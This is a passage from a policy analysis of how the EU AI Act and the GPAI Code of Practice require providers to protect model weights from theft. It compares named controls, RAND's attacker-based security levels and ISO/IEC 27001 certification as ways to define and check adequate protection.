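The new design also creates a weakness, because whoever controls the central service can approve a false server and obtain keys to every copy. The provider could address this by requiring two administrators to approve each new server and keeping logs that neither can alter. With those additions, the replacement seems at least as strong as the listed measure. Storing the key in an ordinary file on the same drive as the weights would not be an adequate replacement, since anyone who took the drive would have both. The provider must justify the replacement in the Model Report it gives the AI Office.

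Eight of the 25 objectives are easier to satisfy formally because they require only the "reduction" of a risk, without specifying by how much. A yearly reminder about suspicious emails reduces the risk of social engineering slightly, but it would be a poor substitute for email filters. Measure 6.2 is the main obstacle to a provider making that swap, because it also requires mitigations to be appropriate and to meet the Security Goal.

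### How the text changed during drafting

Independent experts appointed by the Commission to write the Code published a second draft in December 2024. *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, a joint paper from model providers, called the draft's security section overly prescriptive and its controls untested. Google's German subsidiary filed the paper in the German parliament's lobbying register (Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Regelungsvorhabens*, 2025; Lobbyregister, *Google Germany GmbH*, 2025).

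The providers wanted to delete the measures on stored weights and on access to them, arguing that intellectual property law already protects weights. This argument is weak because such law gives a developer a claim against a thief but does not prevent the theft, and its purpose is to protect the owner rather than the public. Some of the narrower objections were better. The providers considered the term "algorithmic insights" too unclear, opposed a rule that weights must be stored on dedicated devices, and warned that disclosing where weights are stored could help attackers.

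Microsoft made a similar case in *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, asking for measures based on risk and outcomes, with details drawn from technical standards such as ISO/IEC 27001 where feasible. Its German subsidiary sent the paper to the economy ministry on 10 February 2025, according to Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (2025).

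The next version, the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), appeared in March and did set a minimum. Signatories would have to meet "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent". SL3 is the third of RAND's five security levels. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, included the same minimum in an example policy for developers. Commitment 6 of the final Code of July 2025 does not mention SL3.

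| | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum attackers | Well-resourced non-state groups and insiders, at RAND SL3 or equivalent | Non-state groups as defined in the glossary, insiders and other expected attackers |
| Stronger attackers | Higher goals, such as SL4 or SL5, as specified in the measures | Those the provider expects, in light of its models' capabilities |
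| Assets | Unreleased weights and associated assets, such as algorithmic insights, training data and training code | Models and their physical infrastructure |
| Standard of controls | State of the art | Appropriate, including Appendix 4 or equivalents |

The minimum changed less than the removal of SL3 suggests, because the outside attacker described in the glossary is almost the same as the one SL3 is meant to stop. The requirements above the minimum were weakened more. The third draft committed signatories to meet higher security goals, such as SL4 and SL5, in circumstances specified by its measures, while the final text lets the provider decide whether it expects a stronger attacker. The final text cites RAND's report only as an example of guidance against which a provider can compare its security in the Model Report.

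The published drafting principles support arguments both for and against naming a security level. In the third draft, the drafters called for specific measures that providers can clearly understand, which favours a named level. But they also called for flexibility, proportionality and the avoidance of unnecessary "proxy terms or metrics", and a level from an outside research report could count as such a proxy. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) reports that the chairs stressed the need to balance clear commitments with flexibility. None of these principles mentions SL3, so any explanation for its removal is an inference.

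Industry pressure is one possible explanation, but the evidence for it is mixed. The joint paper had asked for "outcome-based security goals" instead of detailed rules, and SL3 is fairly close to such a goal. Microsoft's *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* asked the drafters to simplify the security commitment and merge it with others, but did not object to SL3. In May 2025, EuroISPA (2025) and other trade associations warned that the Code could create legal uncertainty and deter companies from signing, although their warning was not specifically about security. Because the Code is voluntary, the drafters had good reason to take that risk seriously.

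The industry got part of what it wanted. The final text drops "algorithmic insights" and does not require dedicated devices, and the registry of copies is internal. However, the measures on stored weights and access to them remain in Appendices 4.2 and 4.3.

### How much the provider still decides

The Code makes the duty much more concrete. Before it, a provider could claim that "adequate" protection required only defences against amateur hackers. Signatories can no longer claim that, and they have to account for 25 objectives. But two signatories with similar models can still choose different security goals. One might plan only for criminals and insiders, while the other also plans for foreign intelligence services. Appendix 4 gives both the same list, even though the second would need much stronger security.

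Adopting every listed control does not guarantee compliance either, because the provider must still show that its security meets the Security Goal. Measure 8.1, on responsibilities within the company, describes an arrangement under which the provider is presumed to have fulfilled the measure. Measure 6.2 has no such presumption.

The phrase "as appropriate" qualifies five of the 25 listed measures: encryption, confidential computing, external reviews, red-teaming and bug bounties. It is particularly awkward in the encryption measure, which requires weights to be "always encrypted during transportation and storage as appropriate". This could mean that the provider must always encrypt weights but may choose a suitable method, or that it may leave them unencrypted where encryption seems inappropriate. The first reading fits the word "always" better.

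The Code's glossary limits "appropriate" to what is suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. Under the recitals, appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. A provider could not skip red-teaming just because it is expensive, but it could argue that a small exercise is enough, since Appendix 4 does not define "frequent" or set a minimum size. Its only numerical thresholds are 256-bit security and the six-month check on access.

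Like Article 55, Commitment 6 of the final Code covers only the model and its physical infrastructure, not the algorithms and data sets that recital 115 also mentions. The general network controls still help protect algorithms and data, but the registry, encryption and access restrictions apply only to weights. A company could therefore follow Appendix 4.2 and still keep its most valuable training methods in a document that thousands of employees can open.

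The glossary's definition of exfiltration still includes "associated assets", a term left over from the broader version, although the final text no longer defines that term. The AI Office could use this to argue that defences against insiders should cover more than weights, but it would be weak grounds for a fine.

### How a list of named controls ages

Suppose an AI developer announced that one of its models had found a mathematical weakness in some widely used cryptography, but didn't name the algorithms or reveal the method, to avoid helping attackers. Other providers would know that some encryption was weaker than they had thought, but not whether their own was affected.

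Such an announcement would not by itself show that the Code's encryption measure had failed. Computers use one type of algorithm to agree on keys and sign data, and normally a different type to encrypt large stored files. A weakness in the first type could expose weights in transit, because their encryption usually depends on a key exchange, but leave stored weights safe.

The Code's phrase "at least 256-bit security" specifies a strength, not an algorithm. In the usual sense of the term, an algorithm has 256-bit security if the best known attack takes about 2^256 steps. If someone published an attack that took only 2^100 steps, the algorithm would no longer qualify, and a provider that kept using it would no longer be following the listed measure, without any change to the Code. The references to TPMs and 802.1X are less durable, because both would stay on the list even if someone found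 a serious flaw in them.

The Code partly addresses outdated controls. Under Measure 1.3, a provider must reassess its safety and security framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework is no longer adequate. One such ground is that a security measure has become, or is likely to become, materially less effective. A provider therefore could not defend a control that no longer works just because Appendix 4 still lists it.

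This remedy depends on the provider knowing about the problem. While a weakness stays secret, most companies have no reason to replace the affected algorithm, but a signatory that discovers the weakness itself has grounds to reassess its security immediately. Two providers using identical encryption could therefore have different duties under the Code until the one that knows about the weakness warns the other.

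## Measuring protection by the attacker it can withstand

A security level specifies the attacker that a provider's finished defences should stop, rather than the controls the provider should install. The best-known scale of this kind comes from RAND (2024), and the Code's third draft took "SL3" from it. RAND studied the theft, copying and imitation of model weights, but not sabotage or the misuse of a model through ordinary accounts, so its security levels cover only part of what providers should consider under recital 115.

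### How RAND built the scale

The researchers interviewed 32 experts, of whom 14 worked at leading AI companies and six held national security posts in government. With the experts' help, they sorted attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, according to the people, skills, time, money and infrastructure behind each attack.

The researchers next listed 38 attack vectors, meaning methods that bring an attacker closer to the weights. These range from exploiting unpatched software to bribing an employee or breaking in with weapons. The researchers included a method if they found a real attack that used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified to examples that remain secret.

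The experts then estimated how feasible each method is for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). According to RAND, tricking staff into giving access is moderately feasible even for amateurs and highly feasible for criminal syndicates. Bribery is barely feasible for a lone hacker but quite feasible for a syndicate, which has the money and contacts. Reading secrets from a computer's side effects, such as its radio emissions, is very hard for anyone weaker than a state intelligence service and only moderately feasible for the strongest states.

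These estimates largely determine the level at which each defence belongs. A defence against an attack method first appears at the lowest level whose attacker scores above 1 for that method. Bribery first scores above 1 at OC3, so most defences against insiders appear at the third level, SL3. Protection against radio emissions starts at SL4. The researchers then adjusted the five lists of measures, which they call benchmarks, in further rounds with the experts.

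The scores estimate how an attack would go against an average technology company with only basic security. A regulator would most want to know how often a criminal syndicate would fail against a company that had adopted every SL3 measure, but RAND didn't score that and relied instead on the experts' general judgement.

### The five attackers and the five levels

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. The table lists the size of operation that defines each class and a few typical controls.

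| Level | Attacker it should stop | Typical controls |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: one person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Second login check, regular software updates, access logs |
| SL2 | OC2: one capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, compulsory outside reviews |
| SL3 | OC3: ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | Dedicated devices for weights, approval by several people for sensitive access, well-funded outside attack exercises |
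| SL4 | OC4: 100 specialists with state support, a year, up to $10 million | Isolated storage, output limits built into hardware, confidential computing |
| SL5 | OC5: 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | Storage with no outside network connection, supervised access for everyone, formally verified hardware |

OC3 includes both criminal syndicates and insiders such as disgruntled researchers, who have far less money and hacking skill but already have access that a syndicate has to gain. RAND groups the two because defending against either costs about the same, although the measures only partly overlap.

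The biggest practical change comes between SL3 and SL4. At SL3, a company can still use fairly ordinary equipment if it limits who and what can reach the weights. At SL4, it can no longer trust software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points, and may have to change how it builds data centres. RAND is also more cautious about SL5, saying only that a system at that level "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart its attacker, whereas a system at the first four levels "can likely thwart" its attacker.

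The controls in the Code's Appendix 4 correspond to several of RAND's security levels (SLs). Bug bounties appear at SL2, 802.1X at SL3, and confidential computing and staff integrity tests at SL4. But the appendix requires outside reviews only under certain conditions, while RAND requires them from SL2. The appendix also omits the approval by several people that RAND expects at SL3. A provider that adopts the whole appendix has therefore not reached any particular level.

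### Why the weakest route decides

An attacker can often reach the same model weights by several separate routes, and extra spending on defending one route does not make up for a gap in another. Suppose there are ten independent routes, an attacker tries all of them, and the defence on each has a 95% chance of holding. The chance that all ten hold is 0.95^10, or about 60%. For a 95% chance overall, each defence would need about a 99.5% chance of holding.

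Overall protection falls further when one route is much weaker than the rest. If nine routes each have a 99% chance of holding and the tenth, a forgotten backup, has a 50% chance, the chance that all ten hold is about 46%. Making the nine stronger routes perfect would raise this only to 50%, while bringing the backup up to 99% would raise it to about 90% and might require only deleting a file.

Real routes are not fully independent, because a stolen administrator account can open several of them and a good monitoring team can guard several. If all ten routes held or failed together, the chance that they all hold would be 95%, so 60% is a pessimistic figure. The advice to fix the worst route first does not depend on that figure.

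Layers of defence along a single route have the opposite effect. If each layer independently stops four attacks in five, one attack in 25 gets past two layers and about one in 390,000 gets past eight. RAND calls for two independent layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Independence is hard to achieve, though, because two products from the same supplier may share a flaw.

### How a level could work as a legal test

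To apply the test, the AI Office, or the provider in its Security Goal under the Code, would first decide which class of attacker the model's abilities would attract. It would then ask whether an attacker of that class could still reach the weights by any route.

Suppose a provider must meet SL3 because its model finds serious software flaws better than any open-weight model does, and criminal groups would want it. An assessor checks the routes of attack that RAND considers feasible for OC3. A stolen password is not enough, because access to the weights also requires a physical security key. A bribed engineer cannot export the weights without a colleague's approval. But a contractor keeps a compressed copy of the weights on a test server that requires only a password. The provider fails the test because of this copy, however secure its main data centre is, and the AI Office knows what to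 ask it to fix.

This approach fits the two-stage test from the Bulgarian data protection case. A judge can use RAND's list of attack vectors to identify the possible breaches in a structured way, and its attacker classes to state how strong an attacker the provider should have prepared for. The ruling itself provides no way to state that.

Choosing which attacker to protect against is the harder step. A legal test should consider everyone with a motive to steal the model, including those who would only pass it on, because the thief and the eventual user can be different people. A criminal syndicate could steal the model and sell it, or an angry employee could publish it. This weakens the argument that a model that helps amateurs make a biological weapon needs only SL2, because amateurs are poor thieves. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the AI developer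 Google DeepMind reasons in roughly this way in its safety policy.

The test also needs a time period. RAND's feasibility scores concern a single operation, but the most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. If a provider faces ten such attempts over a model's life and each has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 18%. A law would therefore have to specify whether protection must be likely to stop a single attack or likely to keep the weights safe for, say, three years.

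### Extending the scale to state attackers and training methods

In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft written for the SL5 Task Force, sets out requirements intended to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. The Task Force is a non-profit group whose technical members include security engineers from AI developers. It wants developers to be able to move to SL5 within six months of deciding to, so the first version, from March 2026, concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, hardware and staff vetting.

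The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US government's standards agency. The catalogue leaves blanks for each organisation to fill in, and an overlay fills them for a particular purpose. For example, one control requires double-door entrances that stop people from following a colleague inside, but leaves the locations blank, and the overlay fills in every entrance and exit of the protected zone. Another control requires two people to approve sensitive actions. The overlay applies it especially to operations on protected models and their encryption keys, and requires at least one approver of any operation on weights to come from the most strictly vetted group. The draft covers 43 controls in ten families this way.

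Under these rules, a developer would keep its most sensitive work on a network with no outside connection. The weights would sit on that network in "weight enclaves", isolated areas that each occupy a single site and run only software the developer has tested and digitally signed. A physical limit would restrict how much data can leave an enclave, and larger transfers would require encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that training one model across several distant sites might then be infeasible.

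This format suits legal use better than RAND's benchmarks because auditors already know how to check an organisation against the NIST catalogue. But a developer could meet all 43 controls in the overlay and still not reach SL5, which also requires most of the controls in existing high-security standards. Later versions of the overlay will map these. Many of the building rules also come from US intelligence standards, which an EU regulator could not simply adopt.

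The second extension concerns training methods and design know-how. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a July RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), lists 44 attack vectors and five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, matched to the same five attackers. Six of the vectors are new, including drawing secrets out of researchers in conversation, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, and learning from former employees. These vectors matter because a valuable training method, unlike 800 gigabytes of weights, may be short enough to explain in a phone call.

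The main defence is to divide the knowledge so that few people hold all of it. At ISL2, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. At ISL3, software enforces this through formal compartments, and at ISL4 each compartment also has its own encryption keys. At ISL5, people with access to the most sensitive compartments work in separate facilities and cannot belong to two compartments at once.

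A developer may reasonably choose different levels for its weights and its methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights. That combination would also fit Article 55, which does not cover training recipes. ISL5 restricts access to people cleared by a single country and rules out routine sharing with foreign governments, so a US developer at that level might be unable to show Commission officials some of what it was protecting.

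### The levels that developers have reached

Leading AI companies are broadly at SL3, according to the 2026 newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap*, but some of their measures go further. For example, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes allowing only approved programs to run, which is an SL4 measure. The report also describes limits on outgoing data, but Anthropic enforces them in the network, while SL4 requires enforcement in hardware.

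The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that some developers commit to protecting weights from criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* page states that current best practice falls short of SL5, the top of the scale, and will probably still fall short when AI systems can automate AI research.

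The SL3 estimate deserves only moderate confidence because it is one author's assessment, drawn largely from public information, and developers have good reasons not to publish full details of their defences. The same article describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access the company had given a contractor. Although using a model is not the same as copying its weights, the incident involved a route through a supplier, which an SL3 assessment has to cover.

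The lack of known thefts does not show that security is good. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, no theft of model weights had been confirmed and publicly documented as of December 2025, although RAND counts at least one leak of a leading model. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the major attacks by states they knew of had never become public.

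### The case for putting a level into law

Security levels let officials compare providers. If one provider claims SL2 and another SL4, an official can see that they are preparing for very different attackers, which two long lists of controls might not reveal. Researchers already use the attacker classes as a shared vocabulary. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses them to describe the criminals in its risk models, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) discusses them when it considers who might misuse open-weight models.

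A level also ties the duty to the harm a theft could do, because the required level, unlike the 10^25 threshold, can rise with a model's abilities. A required level matters because providers have weak commercial reasons to choose a high one themselves. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* gives the example of a foreign state that plants hidden access in a company's systems for use in a future war. The company's profits do not suffer in peacetime, and a company that spends heavily on security when its competitors do not may fall behind them.

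Finally, setting a protection level lets providers adopt better techniques as they appear. A new chip that protected weights while a model was running could replace older measures without a change to the law. This works only if the law defines the level by the attacker it must withstand and treats RAND's benchmarks as guidance, because binding benchmarks would have the same problems as a fixed list of measures.

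### Objections and replies

The scale rests on the judgement of experts who disagreed with one another. Their opinions on SL4 and SL5 ranged from the view that SL3 measures would stop every attacker to the view that nothing could seriously hinder the strongest states. Some insisted that only a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others thought such a limit unnecessary or unworkable. Nearly half of the interviewees worked for the companies that a legal standard would regulate.

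However, the experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and disagreed mainly about details at SL3, so a legal minimum of SL3 would have much firmer support than a requirement to reach SL4. Courts that judge security without a scale also rely on expert opinion, and a published scale at least lets the other side see and challenge the assumptions.

Another objection is that the benchmarks were not meant for this use. RAND calls them "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a co-author's company, describes them as preliminary. No body certifies that a developer has reached a given level, so a claim of SL3 is only the developer's own assessment.

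This is a good reason not to treat the benchmarks as a checklist that proves compliance, but they could still put the burden on a provider that lacked an SL3 measure to show how it closed the same route in another way. The SL3 benchmark also includes a test in which an elite, well-funded outside team tries to break in after seeing the system's design and code. A serious attempt would be better evidence of protection than a certificate based on documents.

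Protection against the strongest states may also be unattainable. In 2024, RAND judged that off-the-shelf products and standard methods could not feasibly defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Thiergart and colleagues still don't know whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, or whether anyone can secure long-distance links between sites. Their isolated network is for development, training and internal use. A model that customers query over the internet could not run inside it, so requiring this version of SL5 for every copy of a model would effectively ban selling access to it.

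The law could require different levels for different models, with SL3 as the minimum, SL4 for models whose abilities would attract state attackers, and SL5 only for models that a developer uses internally to automate AI research. Even SL4 would be costly. In a separate report on governing AI security, RAND warns that overly strict requirements could limit innovation and create barriers for small firms. If no provider can protect a very dangerous model from the states likely to want it, the better question may be whether to build the model yet, which falls under the Act's duty to mitigate systemic risks.

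### How AI tools change the attackers

RAND defines its attackers by their people, time and money, and AI tools let them achieve more with each. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models could complete apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024.

Progress since then has been faster. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports a UK government estimate that AI capabilities on benchmark tasks now double at least every four months, compared with every eight months previously. If that pace held for a year, capabilities would grow at least eightfold instead of a little under threefold. The article also reports that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to ten hours in 2026. A company that installs updates once a month was reasonably safe from amateurs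 in 2022 but may now be exposed to them for weeks.

In 2024, finding and exploiting a previously unknown software flaw was barely feasible for an amateur but quite feasible for a syndicate. AI tools narrow that gap, because much of the work consists of reading code and testing ideas. They do much less to help an amateur enter a guarded building, tap a telephone network or place a spy among the staff. The boundaries between OC1, OC2 and OC3 are therefore becoming unreliable for software attacks, but the boundary between criminals and states is still somewhat useful for attacks that rely on physical access or human agents.

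The definitions can accommodate part of this change. RAND defines OC3 as operations "roughly less capable than or comparable to" those of ten experienced professionals with $1 million. If one person with AI tools can do the work of such a team, that person's operation belongs in OC3. Many more people would then qualify for the higher classes, so SL2 would protect against fewer of the world's attackers than it did in 2024, and the case for SL3 as a minimum would be stronger.

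This reading leaves unclear whether the ten professionals have the tools of 2024 or today's, and a team with today's tools is much stronger. The Code's definition of an outside attacker, which closely follows OC3, has the same ambiguity. It would be sensible for lawmakers to specify that the attackers have whatever tools are generally available at the time of the assessment.

The feasibility scores need regular revision because RAND presented them as estimates for the time of writing. At the rate the UK government estimates, AI capabilities would double three times between the yearly reassessments that the Code requires. Providers can use the same AI tools to find and repair their own flaws before attackers exploit them. This should offset some of the attackers' gain, but a provider has to close every route of attack, including those through suppliers' software that it cannot repair itself.

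## What an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate proves about model weights

There are no certificates for RAND's security levels, but tens of thousands of organisations hold one for ISO/IEC 27001, an international security standard. A provider might well offer its certificate as evidence that its protection is adequate.

ISO/IEC 27001 concerns an information security management system (ISMS), a company's organised process for assessing and dealing with its security risks. According to ISO/IEC (2022), people inside and outside an organisation can use the standard to assess whether it can meet its "own information security requirements". This matters for Article 55 because the organisation itself sets the requirements it is assessed against.

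### How a company gets a certificate

The company first sets the scope, meaning the offices, teams, products and machines that the management system covers. Within that scope, it identifies the risks to its information, estimates the likelihood and consequences of each, and compares the results with its own criteria for acceptable risk.

The company then chooses its controls. Annex A of the standard lists 93 in four groups: organisational, people, physical and technological. The company can design its own controls or take them from elsewhere, but it must compare them with Annex A to check that it has not missed a necessary one. It records the result in a Statement of Applicability, which lists the necessary controls and gives reasons for including them and for leaving out any Annex A control. The statement must also show whether each necessary control is in place, so a control can be listed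 before anyone has implemented it. Finally, the managers responsible for each risk approve the risk treatment plan and accept the risk that remains.

An outside certification body, not ISO itself, audits the result and issues the certificate. For example, Anthropic (2025) received a certificate for a related AI standard from Schellman, a firm accredited by a US accreditation board. Another standard, ISO/IEC 27006-1, sets rules on certifiers' competence and impartiality and on the minimum length of an audit, according to CQI's *Updated ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024 giving confidence in certification*. Certificates last three years, with a shorter surveillance audit each year (Salesforce, *ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Certificate*, 2026).

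Auditors check that 14 kinds of required document exist and are fit for purpose, and they may also examine a sample of the controls, according to *ISO/IEC 27001:2022* on the commentary site ISO27001security. Sampling can miss many problems. If a company approved 1,000 requests for access to sensitive systems last year and 20 of the approvals were improper, an auditor who examines 25 at random has about a 60% chance of seeing none of the 20. *Certificate* (2024), which the audit firm EY CertifyPoint issued to Google, gives sampling as a reason it is not meant to provide "any form of assurance on the performance" of the company.

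### The risk that management accepts

A certificate is reasonable evidence that a company makes someone responsible for each risk, repeats its assessments by a consistent method, and corrects the faults found in audits. This is useful because many thefts start with something that nobody was looking after, such as a forgotten backup.

An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate does not show that a provider can stop any particular attacker. Suppose a provider scores the likelihood and consequences of each risk from 1 to 5, multiplies the two scores, and acts on any result of 12 or more. It gives theft of its model weights by a foreign intelligence service a 2 for likelihood and a 5 for consequences. The result is 10, so a manager signs to accept the risk and the provider builds no defence against it. If the provider had scored the likelihood as 3, the result would have been 15 and it would have had to act.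 An auditor can question the likelihood score, but the standard does not set the scale or the threshold.

The score for consequences has a similar weakness, because ISO/IEC 27001 requires the company to assess the potential consequences of each risk without specifying who would suffer them. A company can therefore count its own losses and leave out harm to the public, which Article 55 addresses.

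Auditors have limited power to object to management's risk decisions. In ISO27001security's example, management decides to accept the risk of malware without installing antivirus software. The auditors may challenge the decision, but if the analysis behind it was sound, they cannot refuse the certificate on that ground alone. A company can also change its Statement of Applicability after the audit without affecting the certificate.

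ISO/IEC 27001 requires a company to determine the relevant requirements of interested parties, which can include regulators, and to decide which of them its management system will address. A provider could therefore include Article 55(1)(d). But the auditor would then have to check the system against a duty of "adequate" protection, when the certificate was supposed to establish what "adequate" means in practice.

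### A valid certificate that misses the training cluster

The scope can leave out the most important machines. For example, a provider might keep two copies of its model's weights on the servers that answer customers' questions and 40 on its training cluster, most of them checkpoints saved during training. If it defines the scope of its management system as its three offices and the customer interface, the training cluster is outside the scope.

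The auditors visit the offices, test the login rules and read the logs of the interface servers. They find that a former employee's account still works, and the provider closes it. The certification body then issues the certificate, although none of the auditors has visited the training cluster, where 15 researchers share one administrator password.

A thief who obtains that password can copy the finished model. The certificate would still be valid and accurate, because the controls within its scope all worked, and the provider would not have broken any rule of the standard. If another company ran the cluster, the provider would have had to consider that dependency when it set the scope, but it could still have left the cluster out.

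The AI Office could discover the gap by comparing the certificate's scope statement, which shows what the auditors covered, with the Code's required registry of weight copies, which shows where the weights are. In this case the registry lists 42 copies, of which the audit covered two. The certificate's logo on the provider's website would not reveal this gap.

### How Annex A compares with the Code's controls

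A provider that puts every machine in scope still has to choose the right controls. The table compares the 25 objectives in the Code's Appendix 4 with the subjects in Annex A. "General terms" means that Annex A covers the subject but not the specific feature the Code requires. Several placements are matters of judgement.

| Group in the Code | Covered by Annex A | General terms only | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
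| General security | Network access, portable devices, software updates | Defences against phishing | None |
| Stored weights | Copying to unmanaged devices, entry to data centres | Encryption | Registry of copies, decryption only into temporary memory, protection in use |
| Interfaces to the weights | Authorised access, software review, limits on direct access | Limits on output | None |
| Insiders | Background checks | Training on insider threats | Containment of the model, checks for tampered training data |
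| Assurance | Monitoring, incident response | Outside reviews, attack exercises, reporting channel for outsiders | Bug bounties, integrity tests of staff |

On this reading, Annex A covers 11 of the objectives, deals with seven in general terms and misses seven. The overlap is largest for ordinary company security, and it grew with the 2022 edition. That edition added a control on preventing data leaks, and companies had to move to it by 31 October 2025, according to ANSI's *ISO/IEC 27001:2013 & ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Comparison*.

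Most of the gaps concern features that distinguish weights from other valuable files. Annex A requires an inventory of information and other assets, but a company could satisfy it with one line reading "model weights, owner: head of research", which would leave out a compressed copy on a test server. Annex A also requires rules on the use of cryptography, but it doesn't set a key strength or require encryption of data during processing. The standard is for organisations of every type, and few of them own a file worth hundreds of millions of euros that must stay decrypted in memory all day to earn money.

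Containment of the model is missing for a different reason. Annex A calls for separate networks and separate development and production environments, both of which would help contain a model. However, these controls are designed for threats from people and malware, so a company could implement them fully and still give an AI coding agent the same access as a senior engineer.

Annex A goes further than the Code in a few places. It requires organisations to separate conflicting duties and areas of responsibility (Dispel, *ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Controls*), so the engineer who requests access to the weights should not also approve the request. The Code has no equivalent requirement. Annex A also has several controls on suppliers, and others on departing staff and the disposal of old equipment. A copy of the weights could plausibly be lost through any of these.

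A company can leave out any Annex A control that it judges unnecessary, so certification does not guarantee that it has controls for even the 11 objectives that Annex A covers. The Statement of Applicability lists the controls the company chose. Google's 2024 certificate records that all 93 controls were in scope, but those controls do not cover the other seven objectives.

### What the leading providers have certified

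Several leading AI companies hold ISO/IEC 27001 certificates, and they mostly describe the scope by listing products they sell to businesses. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists ChatGPT Enterprise, its developer platform and its coding assistant Codex, among others. According to OpenAI's *Security & privacy*, the certificate covers the management systems "supporting" such services, so it may well include the servers that hold the weights customers use. Training clusters do not appear on the list. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* includes a Statement of Applicability, which the AI Office could ask to see.

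Anthropic reports an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate in an article about its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and its developer interface. Mistral answers yes in *Do you have SOC2 or ISO27001 certification?* but doesn't give a scope. The entry for Grok, xAI's chatbot, in Cloud Security Alliance's *Listings for xAI* (2026) is a yes-or-no questionnaire that xAI fills in itself, which is weaker evidence than an audit.

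Google's certificates show how much scopes can differ within one company. The 2024 certificate covers shared infrastructure at more than 100 named data centres, but only "selected production infrastructure" for enterprise customers, so a training cluster in one of these data centres could still be outside the scope. A certificate that EY CertifyPoint (2025) issued a year later covers only advertising products. Google Cloud also lists ISO/IEC 27001 among the certifications for Gemini for Google Cloud, the version of its AI assistant for cloud customers.

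These scopes are not evidence that training clusters are poorly protected. Business customers ask for certificates to get assurance about their own data, so a company has little commercial reason to pay to audit machines that hold none of it. The company may still apply the same controls to the training clusters, but the certificates can't show whether it does.

Some companies also hold a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI. It shares ISO/IEC 27001's structure but covers the responsible development and use of AI more broadly, including testing, transparency and oversight. OpenAI's certificate covers its "products and models", a wider scope than the one stated for its security certificate. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* lists Google's cloud platform, its office software and the Gemini app, and Microsoft lists Microsoft 365 Copilot.

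ISO/IEC 42001 has a wider scope but less security content, and as Google Cloud acknowledges, it does not mandate specific AI controls. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test*, Microsoft's latest audit for Copilot found no departures from the standard, but the auditors were evaluating matters such as governance, data management and human oversight. A provider could get the same result and still have weak protection against theft. ISO/IEC 42001 could help with Article 55 in one way, because it requires a company to assess how its AI systems could affect individuals and society. A provider could use that assessment to score the consequences of theft under ISO/IEC 27001, instead of counting only its own losses.

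### The case for building on the standard

Despite these limits, there are good reasons to reuse ISO/IEC 27001 rather than invent a new scheme. Accredited auditors already exist in many countries, and a certificate from one country is readily understood in another, which matters because many providers are outside the EU. A company that already pays for yearly audits could extend them to its training cluster for much less than starting afresh. Unlike a list of technical controls, the standard also requires senior managers to provide resources and review the results.

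In a report for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, titled *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation*, Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow (2023) argue that AI is essentially software, so existing standards such as ISO/IEC 27001 can reduce some of its risks if companies get specific guidance on how to apply them. They see limits to this approach because AI also depends on hardware and infrastructure, the right measures depend on the particular system, and existing standards seem not to address the traceability of data and AI components. The traceability gap resembles the missing registry of weight copies.

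ISO27001security lists fewer and less damaging incidents among the benefits of the standard, but gives no figures. Even a comparison of breach rates between certified and uncertified companies would be hard to interpret. Companies that seek a certificate may have been more careful to begin with, which would exaggerate the standard's benefit. They may also be larger and more attractive to attackers, or better at noticing breaches, which would make the standard look less effective than it is. An average across the nearly 60,000 certified organisations counted in a 2021 survey would also mostly reflect ordinary crime, so the AI Office could learn little from it about a well-funded attempt to steal one company's weights.

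### Three ways to close the gap

The easiest change would be for the AI Office to disregard any certificate whose scope doesn't include every place where the provider trains, stores or runs the model, and the systems that control access to those places. Auditors could check the scope against the registry of copies. In the example above, the provider would have had to include the training cluster, and the first audit would probably have revealed the shared password.

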